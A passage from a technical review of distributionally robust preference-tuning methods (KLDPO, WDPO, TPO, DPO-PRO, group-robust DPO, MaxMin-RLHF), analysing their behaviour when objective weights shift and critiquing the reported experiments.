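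KLDPO can produce exactly this ratio. For any pair, the loss under one label exceeds the loss under the opposite label by the margin m, so the ratio of the weights is exp(m/τ). With a margin of 1.6 and τ = 0.5 it is 24.5. But training responds by shrinking the margin, and a smaller margin weakens the adversary. If all pairs are of this kind, the process settles where the reweighted labels agree with the model:

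1.6 − m/τ = m, and therefore m = 1.6 · τ/(1 + τ)

KLDPO's margin is 0.53 for τ = 0.5 and 0.008 for τ = 0.005, compared with 1.6 for ordinary DPO. The matched model for the reversed weights would have a margin of −1.6. KLDPO still favours the response that the training mixture preferred, but less strongly, as ordinary DPO would if the labels were noisier.

Fixing the radius instead of τ leads to a similar result. Once the KL radius reaches 0.29, the set includes evenly split labels, and the best worst-case margin is zero because the adversary can choose labels that penalize a preference in either direction. Covering the reversal takes a radius of 1.06, well past that point. If every pair is like this one, robust training that covers the reversal leaves the model at the reference.

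### Labels that never vary

If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, the minority label has probability zero. The KL divergence to the reversed mixture is then infinite, so no finite radius includes that mixture.

How the labels were made therefore matters. Xu and colleagues say they sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model in their GPT-2 test on emotions. For the test on pairs of ArmoRM objectives, they write only that "a mixed metric" determined the chosen response, and they don't mention sampling. For a third test, on general benchmarks, they scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest with the lowest.

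ArmoRM's scores differ so little that sampling labels from them without rescaling would have made the labels nearly random. So the response with the higher score was probably labeled as preferred. If so, the KL set didn't contain the changes of weight that the experiment tested, and the guarantee doesn't explain any gains under those changes.

Reweighting might still help with such labels. Under equal weights, each objective decides some of the conflicts. An adversary that gave more weight to pairs decided by truthfulness would make the data look as if truthfulness had counted for more. But KLDPO has no information about which objective decided a pair, and it gives more weight to whichever pairs have a high loss.

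WDPO has a different limitation. Its theory treats the label as part of the example and lets the adversary flip it at some cost, but its implementation lets the adversary move only the text embeddings. The adversary could imitate a flip by swapping the embeddings of the two responses, but the gradient penalty is accurate only for small moves.

DRO-REBEL replaces the yes-or-no label with a reward difference, which an adversary could change gradually from 1.6 to −1.6. A Wasserstein set can include this change, but Sahu and Wells's printed algorithm defines an example as a prompt and two responses, so its penalty does not account for changes in the reward difference.

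### TPO gives labels their own radius

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, lets the adversary change the labels directly and has separate radii for the mix of user groups and for the prompts. Each training step first searches for the small changes to the prompt embeddings that raise the loss most, holding both responses fixed. It then shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss and updates the model. Under similar assumptions about log-linear models and coverage, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs in the smallest group.

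For labels, the adversary may reverse each observed label with a probability of up to ρ. Write the DPO loss as ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the preferred response. If the adversary reverses the label with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

because ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m. When the margin is positive, the adversary does most damage with ε = ρ. When it is negative, the model already ranks the pair wrongly, and a reversed label would only lower the loss, so the adversary leaves it alone. The loss therefore gains a penalty of ρ times the positive part of the margin.

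Ordinary DPO always lowers the loss on a single pair by raising its margin. With the penalty, the best margin is finite:

m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) if ρ is below one half, and 0 otherwise

Jian and Yang's benchmark runs used label radii from 0.005 to 0.05, which give best margins from 5.3 down to 2.9. These values limit overconfidence without making the model indifferent.

For positive margins, the penalised loss is identical to label smoothing, a standard technique that assumes each label has a fixed probability of being wrong. The two losses differ only on pairs the model ranks wrongly, where TPO pushes slightly harder toward the observed label.

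In the example with leads of +2 and −2, suppose the observed label favours the response that leads on the first objective. Labellers with the reversed weights would disagree with that label 83% of the time, so the set needs a radius of 0.83 to include them. But the best margin is already zero at a radius of 0.5, so a model fully protected against the reversal would learn nothing from the pair. A radius of 0.05 only allows label probabilities of 0.95 or more, which excludes even the 0.83 that the training mixture implies.

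TPO also applies the same label radius to every pair in a group. If one response leads by 2 on both objectives, labellers prefer it 88% of the time whatever the weights, yet the penalty on its margin is as large as for a pair on which the objectives conflict. A radius big enough to cover preferences that reverse when the weights change would stop the model from learning from pairs on which the objectives agree.

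### DPO-PRO and the case against over-cautious sets

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that an uncertainty set over the whole data distribution is too cautious. Such a set lets the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, and preparing for these can slow learning on the data the model sees. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so more data reduces the uncertainty about both. Uncertainty about preferences persists because people disagree, change their minds and make mistakes, and automated judges also err. The argument fits mixture shift, which affects only the preference labels.

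Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that labellers prefer the first response. For each pair, the adversary may choose any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

The worst choice is q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model favours the first response and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, cut off at 0 and 1. Finding the worst case with this formula takes almost no computation, and DPO-PRO needs none of the approximations in WDPO and KLDPO. The result is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the margin, and this penalty is usually strongest when q is near one half.

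In the example, q is 0.83. A radius of 0.1 lowers the worst-case probability to 0.71 and the best margin from 1.6 to 0.91. The best margin reaches zero at a radius of 0.79, but the set does not include the reversed preference until the radius reaches 3.16. With DPO-PRO, as with TPO, the model therefore stops learning from the pair long before the set is large enough to cover the reversal.

The penalty also depends on how uncertain a label is, which is a poor predictor of how much the label would change under new weights. Suppose one response leads by 4 on the first objective and trails by 4 on the second. Then q is 0.96 under the training mixture and 0.04 under the reversed one, but an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can lower the training value only to 0.90. If one response instead leads by 0.1 on both objectives, q is 0.52 under any weights. The same adversary can lower it to 0.37, so the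 best margin is zero even though changing the weights would not affect this pair's label.

Some of this mismatch arises because Kim and colleagues designed DPO-PRO mainly for noisy preferences. They simulate a shift by reversing training preferences with a fixed probability, which adds label noise instead of changing the weights.

If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the set contains only that label and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Developers can restore some protection by smoothing the labels. They can also estimate q from several people's votes, repeated queries to a language model judge, or a reward model's scores.

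A set built specifically for changes of weight would treat pairs differently. Whatever the weights, a response's combined lead lies between its smallest and largest leads on the separate objectives. With leads of +2 and −2, the label probability can range from 0.12 to 0.88, and the best worst-case margin is zero. With leads of +2 and +0.5, it ranges from 0.62 to 0.88, and the best worst-case margin is 0.5. The model would therefore learn no preference from conflicting pairs but would keep learning from the others. To compute these ranges, the developer would need a separate score for each objective.

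## What did the tests of robust training under changed mixtures find?

The guarantees don't cover a change of weights that reverses preferences, so only experiments can show whether robust training helps with mixture shift. Xu and colleagues tested WDPO and KLDPO by tuning models on one known mixture and evaluating them on others. Sahu and Wells did the same for DRO-REBEL in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, and Jian and Yang did it for TPO. All three papers report that the new methods beat DPO when the mixture changes. But in several tests the new methods also beat DPO when the mixture stays the same, which suggests ordinary DPO with gentler settings might do as well.

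### Trained on fear, judged on anger

The simplest test by Xu and colleagues uses GPT-2 and a collection of short English texts labelled by emotion. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to score texts from 0 to 1 for each of five emotions, and it reached 84% accuracy on new texts. They then gave another copy the first four tokens of each text, sampled two continuations, and scored each continuation for anger and fear. The training labels came from a mixture that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9. They tuned with DPO, WDPO and KLDPO for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and judged the results by mixtures with progressively more weight on anger. They also ran the test with the geometric mixture instead of the weighted sum.

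DPO did best when the evaluation weights were close to the training weights and did much worse as the weight moved to anger. The scores of WDPO and KLDPO stayed about the same across the whole range, and both methods beat DPO under the shift. Xu and colleagues present these results as curves, give no numbers in the text and mention no repeated runs, so the size and reliability of the gains are uncertain.

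For the weighted sum, each curve also contains less information than it seems to. If a model's texts average A for anger and F for fear, its score at an anger weight of a is

a · A + (1 − a) · F

This is a straight line from F to A, so DPO's decline shows only that its texts score higher for fear than for anger, which was the aim of the training. A level line means a model's texts score about equally for both.

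Light tuning can also produce a nearly level line, as the earlier example with three answers shows. The table gives the scores of models tuned with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on truthfulness, both under those weights and when the two weights are swapped.

| Tuning | Score at (0.9, 0.1) | Score at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

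The model with β = 1 loses far less from the reversal than the one with β = 0.25, although both were trained on the same mixture, without any training to handle a different one.

KLDPO may do nothing more than this. The previous section showed that, when labellers choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, KLDPO shrinks a pair's margin by a factor of τ/(1 + τ). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the same calculation applies to each pair separately, so every margin shrinks by the same factor. KLDPO then gives exactly the model that ordinary DPO would give with a larger penalty:

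β′ = β · (1 + τ)/τ

Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and τ between 0.5 and 1 in the Emotion test, which ideally corresponds to ordinary DPO with β between 0.2 and 0.3. Real training only approximates this ideal case, but DPO with a larger β is still the obvious comparison. The published test doesn't include it or the untuned GPT-2.

The labels also make overfitting likely. Xu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the emotion scores. Without rescaling, two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the better text is labelled as preferred at most 73% of the time, and usually less. A model trained on such labels 40 times can memorise many of the wrong ones.

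Sahu and Wells repeated the test with seven methods, again with a training weight of 0.1 on anger. The performance of DPO and plain REBEL fell linearly as the weight on anger rose. The chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL was the most stable, followed by the KL and Wasserstein versions. WDPO and KLDPO showed only "modest improvements" over DPO, a weaker result than Xu and colleagues describe.

This version of the test used 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds, so memorising labels should have been less of a problem. But the reported learning rate was only 0.0000005. The optimiser changes each parameter by roughly that amount per step, so one step per round, 40 in total, would leave the model almost unchanged. The methods would differ clearly only with many steps per round. The evaluation also used only one text for each of the 64 test prompts, so the standard error of an average score could be as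 high as 0.06.

The paper also describes its emotion scorer in two ways. In the main text, it scores each emotion independently, but in the appendix, it is a classifier whose scores sum to one. With such a classifier, no text could score high for both anger and fear, and a level line could not lie above 0.5.

### Objectives outside the training labels

Xu and colleagues' second test is closer to practical use. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and an equal mixture of two ArmoRM objectives determined which was better. Xu and colleagues tuned separate models on three such mixtures, then judged every model on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and honesty, and on its overall score.

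| Objectives in the training mixture | Which of the five test scores were trained |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness and complexity | None |
| Helpfulness (UltraFeedback) and coherence | Coherence |
| Correctness and helpfulness (both HelpSteer) | Correctness and helpfulness |

WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores for all three mixtures. Xu and colleagues describe three of the five as unseen in training, but this is accurate only for the last row. Some unseen objectives also nearly duplicate trained ones, as with ArmoRM's two helpfulness scores, and this makes the test easier.

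The last row is the most informative. If the robust models score higher on both correctness and helpfulness, they also score higher on an equal mixture of the two, which is the training mixture. Robustness to a shift can't explain that gain, because the mixture hasn't shifted.

Another test leads to the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues again trained on equal weights, then judged the models at seven weights from 0 to 1 for three pairs of objectives: honesty and complexity, helpfulness and coherence, and truthfulness and complexity. Each model's scores again lie on a straight line, so a robust model's lead over DPO at equal weights is the average of its leads at weights 0 and 1. For honesty and complexity, Xu and colleagues report that WDPO and KLDPO clearly beat DPO in both directions, so both must also have beaten it at the training mixture. For helpfulness and coherence, they describe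 only WDPO as particularly robust.

These results differ from those of the Emotion test, in which DPO was best near the training weights, possibly because DPO had overfitted. All the models in the first ArmoRM test trained for four epochs, with β at only 0.01. Xu and colleagues found that DPO did best after two epochs in a separate test on general benchmarks. That test used different labels, so the best stopping point may differ, and Xu and colleagues report no early-stopped DPO model in the tests of changed mixtures.

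A second possibility is that the robust methods trained more effectively. A model that moves further from the reference model can also reach a higher raw score. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart without knowing how far each model moved or how it scored on the training pairs.

Sahu and Wells ran a similar test on the same 1-billion-parameter model, with 128 test prompts. They report that DPO and plain REBEL did noticeably worse on honesty, coherence and the overall score, which were not training objectives. WDPO and KLDPO did better, and the robust versions of REBEL did better still. The paper describes the two training objectives as equally weighted but also gives a training weight of 0.1. This discrepancy matters less because the two objectives appear to be correctness and helpfulness, which measure nearly the same thing.

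Sahu and Wells treat the shaded area on a radar chart as a measure of overall robustness. That area depends on the order of the axes, so it doesn't correspond to the score under any mixture. The ranking of methods on each axis is more meaningful.

### A shift from 0.2 to 0.8, with repeated runs

Jian and Yang provide the best numerical evidence, because they ran each method three times and reported the variation. They also used the emotion texts, and in training they weighted anger at 0.2 and fear at 0.8. The model generated eight continuations of each prompt, and Jian and Yang paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.02.

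They changed the mixture by reversing the weights, built new test pairs, and measured how often the tuned model's margin favoured the higher-scoring response. This tests whether a model ranks given texts correctly, whereas the other two papers scored texts that the models wrote.

| Model | Method | Accuracy at training mixture, % | Accuracy at changed mixture, % | Lead over DPO, training | Lead over DPO, changed |
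|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.87 | 82.93 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WDPO | 84.87 | 84.01 | −2.00 | +1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TPO | 86.95 | 85.44 | +0.08 | +2.51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.75 | 86.91 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | WDPO | 87.53 | 85.28 | −1.22 | −1.63 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | TPO | 90.57 | 88.25 | +1.82 | +1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DPO | 78.60 | 73.97 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TPO | 79.69 | 80.14 | +1.09 | +6.17 |
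| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 85.24 | 82.74 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | TPO | 90.55 | 87.36 | +5.31 | +4.62 |

On the smaller Qwen model, WDPO scored two points lower than DPO on the training mixture and one point higher on the changed mixture, which is the tradeoff expected of robust training. On the LLaMA model, it scored lower than DPO on both. Each difference under the changed mixture is between two and three standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs per method.

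TPO beat DPO under the changed mixture on all four models, but the reason seems to vary. On the two Qwen models, TPO's lead was larger with the shift than without it. On the two LLaMA models, its lead was slightly larger without the shift, so TPO probably just trained better models.

Jian and Yang's tests of TPO's separate parts on the smaller Qwen model also raise doubts about the explanation. The part that lets an adversary change the labels was meant for this kind of shift, yet alone it raised accuracy under the changed mixture by only 0.35 points over DPO. The part that slightly disturbs the prompt's embeddings raised it by 2.09 points, even though the change in weights did not alter the prompts. Small disturbances to the input are a common way to prevent overfitting, so this result fits the view that the gain comes from general regularisation.

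The shift in weights was mild. DPO's accuracy on the smaller Qwen model fell by less than four points, about what one would expect if 5% of the pairs had reversed and the model ranked the rest as well as before. For the smaller LLaMA model, the corresponding share of reversed pairs is between 2% and 3%. If the new weights had reversed most preferences, a model trained on the old weights would have scored below 50% on the new ones. These tests therefore provide little evidence about mixtures that strongly conflict.

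TPO also had more settings to tune. Jian and Yang list ranges for five of them, 640 combinations in all, and chose among these by accuracy on new pairs from the training mixture. They tuned the other methods over ranges they call comparable, but DPO has no robustness settings and they kept β at 0.1. A search over β, the learning rate and the length of training might have improved DPO too.

Jian and Yang measured worst-group accuracy across six clusters of similar prompts and responses. Under the changed mixture, TPO raised it from 78.2% to 82.3% on the smaller Qwen model but left it almost unchanged on the smaller LLaMA model, at 81.3% compared with 81.4% for DPO.

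### Early stopping and a larger penalty

The gains may come from regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by stopping early or penalising large changes. The clearest sign of this comes from general benchmarks. Xu and colleagues tuned models on the best and worst of ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, as scored by ArmoRM, and tested them on six public benchmarks that the training mixture did not directly target.

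For the 1-billion-parameter model, they report DPO at three stopping points. The averages below weight the six benchmarks equally.

| Method | Average, % | Instruction following (IFEval), % | Average of the other five, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 epochs | 28.3 | 48 | 24.4 |
| DPO, 4 epochs | 27.5 | 48 | 23.4 |
| DPO, 6 epochs | 27.2 | 48 | 23.0 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 28.8 | 53 | 24.0 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 29.3 | 56 | 24.0 |
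| WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.01 | 29.2 | 52 | 24.6 |
| WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.005 | 28.3 | 49 | 24.2 |

DPO stopped early, after two epochs, does about as well as the robust methods except at following instructions. Xu and colleagues also trained the robust methods for two epochs, so early stopping alone can't explain the gain in instruction following, which is large for KLDPO.

The gain might still come from other regularisation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the next table compares the results of Xu and colleagues with Jian and Yang's results for ordinary DPO. Both groups started from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. Xu and colleagues trained for two epochs with β = 0.01, and Jian and Yang for one epoch with β = 0.1.

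| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO (τ = 0.01), Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| Reasoning over long stories (MUSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |
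| Average | 36.8 | 42.0 | 41.8 |

Ordinary DPO with the larger β comes within three points of KLDPO on every benchmark, and both score low on MUSR. The comparison is not controlled, because Jian and Yang also used different prompts, from UltraFeedback, and a learning rate ten times higher. But it shows that the robust objective isn't necessary for scores like these.

The comparison is less close for the 3-billion-parameter model. KLDPO averaged 38.7%, compared with 33.0% for Xu and colleagues' DPO and 37.5% for Jian and Yang's DPO. KLDPO still led Jian and Yang's DPO by more than 12 points on instruction following, so different settings may not explain all of KLDPO's gain.

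The DPO baseline scored 3% in mathematics, which suggests that something went wrong with it. KLDPO's gains are mostly in MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks that require a model to write out its answer. On the other four, which are multiple-choice, the 8-billion-parameter DPO and KLDPO models average 39.0% and 38.8%. A model that has drifted far from its starting point may still recognise correct answers but write badly, or fail to put its answer in the required format.

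The light penalty makes such drift easy. A margin of 2 requires the log-odds to change by 20 when β is 0.1, and by 200 when β is 0.01. Longer training also lowered the 8-billion-parameter DPO model's score on instruction following, which fell from 62% to 53% between the second and fourth epochs.

KLDPO is weak on MUSR, in which a model reads a story and draws conclusions from it. With τ = 0.01, accuracy fell from 40% to 26% on questions about where people would look for objects and from 35% to 28% on assigning people to tasks, but hardly changed on murder mysteries. With τ = 0.005, the overall MUSR score was lower still, at 34%.

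The benchmarks consist of 39 smaller tasks. The 8-billion-parameter KLDPO model with τ = 0.01 beat early-stopped DPO on 22 of them, tied on four and lost on 13. Outside mathematics (seven tasks) and instruction following, it won 14 and lost 13. Xu and colleagues describe the advantage as broad, but these results suggest a large gain in those two areas and little overall change elsewhere.

WDPO's advantage didn't carry over to Jian and Yang's setup. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged 28.0%, compared with 28.3% for DPO, and scored lower on instruction following (47.9% against 51.3%). TPO averaged 28.8%, and Dr. DPO, which targets noisy data, had the highest average at just under 29.0%. On the larger models, TPO scored up to four points higher than DPO on instruction following but about the same on other measures.

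Jian and Yang's other tests were consistent with these results. They reversed some of the training labels and measured accuracy on correct ones. When they reversed labels at random, a method designed for random label errors did best. When they reversed the labels of pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO did best at high reversal rates. They suggest that TPO's penalty on large margins may have reduced overconfidence. They also found that a moderate label radius improved robustness but a very large one could reduce performance, as one would expect from any regulariser.

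### Labels and scores from the same judge

In the tests with known weights, the same reward model, ArmoRM, supplied both the training labels and the final scores. This keeps the weights under control, but ArmoRM's mistakes then count as correct answers. If it overrates long or repetitive responses, for example, a method will appear to improve by producing more of them and will get no credit for avoiding them.

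Sahu and Wells also ran a test with a different judge. They trained models on HelpSteer2 prompts with pairs chosen by ArmoRM, then tested them on HH-RLHF pairs that people had labelled. A model "wins" on a pair if it favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does.

| Method | Wins with 1-billion-parameter model, % | Wins with 8-billion-parameter model, % |
|---|---|---|
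| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| DRO-REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| DRO-REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| DRO-REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Each robust version beats the method it is based on. With the smaller model, the chi-squared version leads DPO by 5.2 points, but only 3.5 of those come from robustness. The other 1.7 come from switching from DPO to plain REBEL. The paper reports uncertainties of about 1.1 to 1.6 points without defining them. They are close to the sampling error for 1,000 pairs, and the test set has at most about that many. WDPO's lead over DPO is therefore hard to separate from chance, but the chi-squared version's lead is more convincing.

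Even so, we can learn little about mixture shift from this test, because the prompts, responses and judges all changed along with the criteria, and nobody knows the weights behind the human labels. Separate results for the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons would have been more informative. A win also requires only a tiny change in the right direction and doesn't show whether the model writes better responses.

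It is also unclear whether the training data included HH-RLHF pairs. Sahu and Wells say in the main text that they kept HH-RLHF entirely for testing. In the appendix, they say they reserved a small part for testing and describe the rest as the training set, though they also mention training on other sources. If the training data included any HH-RLHF pairs, the test would measure ordinary learning more than transfer to a new judge.

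None of the three papers reports a matched model, so the tests show which method scored higher but not how much of the regret it removed. A gain of 0.02 over DPO would remove two-thirds of the regret if the matched model were 0.03 better than DPO, but only one-fifteenth if it were 0.30 better. The models are also small. Those in the tests with known weights had at most 3 billion parameters, and only the general benchmarks and the HH-RLHF test used models with up to 8 billion.

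### A test that would separate robustness from regularisation

A decisive test would compare each robust method with the best regularised version of DPO. This would require training DPO with many values of β and saving each model at several points in training. Plotting the saved models' scores on the training mixture against their scores on the changed mixture would give a curve showing how much ordinary DPO can gain on the changed mixture by giving up performance on the training mixture. A robust method improves on regularised DPO only if its results lie above that curve.

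In the three-answer example, ordinary tuning with β = 1 scores 0.69 under the training mixture and 0.56 under the reversed one. A model that always gave the compromise answer, B, would score 0.70 under both. In the ideal case described above, KLDPO can't produce this better model, because it produces the same models as DPO with a larger β. It is not known whether WDPO, TPO or DRO-REBEL can.

A second check would be to compare the margins, which measure how strongly the model prefers one response to the other, on two kinds of test pairs. The methods would use only the labels, but the experimenter would also have the separate scores for each objective and could use them to sort the pairs by whether the objectives agree or conflict. A method that prepares the model for new weights should shrink the margins where the objectives conflict and leave them large where they agree. Lighter tuning shrinks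 both, so a robust method that shrinks both by the same factor is acting as a regulariser.

Tests should also include a pair of objectives that clearly conflict across responses to the same prompt, such as helpfulness and brevity, and a pair that are near duplicates, such as correctness and helpfulness. Changing the weights on the near duplicates makes almost no difference, so if a robust method beats DPO by as much on them as on the conflicting pair, its gain probably doesn't come from robustness to the weights.

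Such a test would also need the untuned model, a matched model for each evaluation mixture, several runs per method and equal effort in tuning each method. The experimenter should choose settings using only the training mixture, because a developer would not know the later mixture in advance. A second reward model or a group of people should score the final responses. Most of this is feasible at small scale, since Xu and colleagues ran the whole Emotion test on a single graphics processor.

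## What is gained by protecting the worst-served of several named objectives?

A developer who has separate labels or a separate reward model for each objective can let the adversary choose the mixture weights directly. The worst mixture for a model puts all the weight on its weakest objective, so raising the lowest average score raises the guaranteed minimum score across all mixtures. Robust training on pooled labels can't give this guarantee.

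The floor holds only for the objectives that the developer named. Of the three answers in the earlier tuning example, the compromise answer B has the highest floor, at 0.7 on both helpfulness and truthfulness. But B scores only 0.3 on brevity, half the untuned model's average, so a user who also cares about brevity could end up worse off.

Two papers from 2024 brought this idea to preference tuning. Their methods protect groups of users, but the mathematics is the same if each group stands for one objective. *MPO* (2025) describes the rule as giving priority to the worst-performing reward dimension.

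### Group weights in the DPO loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from preference pairs sorted by group and minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

min over π of [ max over g of L_g(π) ] = min over π of [ max over α of Σ_g α_g L_g(π) ]

L_g is the DPO loss on group g's pairs, and the group weights α are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the adversary maximizes the weighted loss by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. This adversary can only reweight whole groups, so it can't single out a mislabelled pair as the adversary in KLDPO can.

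Protecting the worst-served objective handles a change of weights better than TPO and DPO-PRO, which shrink margins even when the objectives agree. Suppose each group cares about one objective. If one response leads another by 2 on both objectives, 88% of each group prefers it, and the best margin is 2 whatever the group weights. If it leads by 2 on one objective and trails by 2 on the other, 88% of one group and 12% of the other prefer it. With equal group weights, the best margin is then zero, so the model learns no preference from this pair but still learns the full margin from pairs on which the objectives agree.

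Group weights, like shares of pooled data, are not quite the same as mixture weights. On the conflicting pair, a weight of 0.75 on the first objective gives a best margin of 0.80 as a group weight and 1.00 as a mixture weight.

Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. At each step, the program draws a group with probability equal to its share of the data, then draws one of the group's pairs and computes the loss. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss / share), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step on the same loss, multiplied by the group's new weight and divided by its share. A group with a fifth of the data is drawn in about a fifth of the steps, so dividing by its share multiplies its loss by five to compensate.

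Changes to the weights accumulate over the run. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With η at 0.5, one average round moves the weights to 0.44 and 0.56. Ten rounds would move them to 0.08 and 0.92 if the losses stayed the same, but normally the model improves on the second group, which slows the change. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its optimum at a rate of T^(−1/2) over T steps when the loss is convex, as it is if the developer trains only the last layer.

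As with single pairs in KLDPO, a group's loss may be high because its members disagree, which no model can change. If 90% of one group's members agree about each pair, no model can get that group's loss below 0.33. If only 60% of another group agree, the minimum is 0.67. The adversary would keep its weight on the second group even after the model had learned all it could from that group's labels.

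### Results, and the softer version

Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently and, in principle, the groups don't compete. The paper proves that the ideal solution under its robust objective is the same as under ordinary preference tuning. Protecting the worst-served group then helps only because real models have limited data and capacity. A developer who doesn't know the later mixture can't name it in the prompt, so the groups compete for a single answer.

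The main test used survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the most popular answer was the preferred response and another answer, chosen at random, was the rejected one. Ramesh and colleagues tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with IPO (identity preference optimization), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that pulls each margin toward a fixed target. Over five runs, group weighting lowered the highest loss among the countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these gains only in plots, without exact numbers.

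The two countries whose weights rose appear to be Egypt and Japan. Both supplied more data than India or China, but the base model did badly on them even before preference tuning. A badly served group is therefore not always small, and balancing the amount of data wouldn't have fixed their poor results.

In simulations with 300 pairs, balancing the data did almost as well as group weighting when the groups differed only in size. Group weighting had a clearer advantage in worst-group loss when the groups also differed in difficulty. But the IPO version sometimes overfitted and then chose worse actions than plain IPO. Ramesh and colleagues say their method offers little when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

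A later test on objectives instead of countries supports that caution. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) applied the same kind of weighting to UltraFeedback's four objectives, with a separate DPO loss for each. GPT-4o compared the tuned models' answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows each model's win rate minus its loss rate on its weakest objective.

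| Training | Gemma-2-2b, weakest objective | Qwen2.5-0.5B, weakest objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.7 | −61.4 |
| Equal weights | +5.2 | −57.4 |
| Extra weight on high-loss objectives | +5.3 | −57.7 |

Protecting the worst-served objective made no visible difference on UltraFeedback. The dataset's objectives mostly agree, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model was heavy (β = 0.5), so there was little to protect against.

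For cases where full protection costs too much, Ramesh and colleagues propose a softer loss:

(1 − χ) · Σ_g μ_g L_g + χ · max over g of L_g

The μ_g are fixed weights, such as equal ones. With χ = 0 this is ordinary weighted training, and with χ = 1 it is full protection. In between, the adversary can choose only weights of the form (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g. For two groups with equal fixed weights and χ = 0.4, each group's weight stays between 0.3 and 0.7. A developer can therefore set χ to match the rough range they expect the later weights to fall in, which isn't possible with τ in KLDPO or ρ₀ in WDPO. The paper leaves the choice of χ to future work.

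### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued that a single reward model can't serve groups with different preferences. A reward model fitted to pooled labels learns the average of the groups' label probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer the first response with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.76, which is 0.14 from the majority's and 0.56 from the minority's.

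Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error in the reward model's parameters for a given group:

error ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their label distributions. The paper derives a similar bound on the alignment gap, so small and unusual groups lose the most.

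The paper calls this an impossibility result. No single model can match every group at once if the groups want different answers to the same prompt. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single model, so it has the same limitation, but it changes which compromise the model makes.

Labels rarely come with group names, so the method must first discover the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that makes that user's choices most probable. It then refits each model to the users assigned to it and repeats both steps. This requires identifiable users with several comparisons each, and the developer must set the number of groups in advance. With 60 simulated users from two groups, the program sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

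In each round of tuning, the program then finds the group whose reward model gives the current language model the lowest average score, and takes a reinforcement learning step to raise that score.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing users from three pairs of groups. GPT-4 also compared the answers to 50 prompts with the untuned model's and judged which were better. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

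| Training | First group, % | Second group, % |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| One reward model, groups 6:1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |

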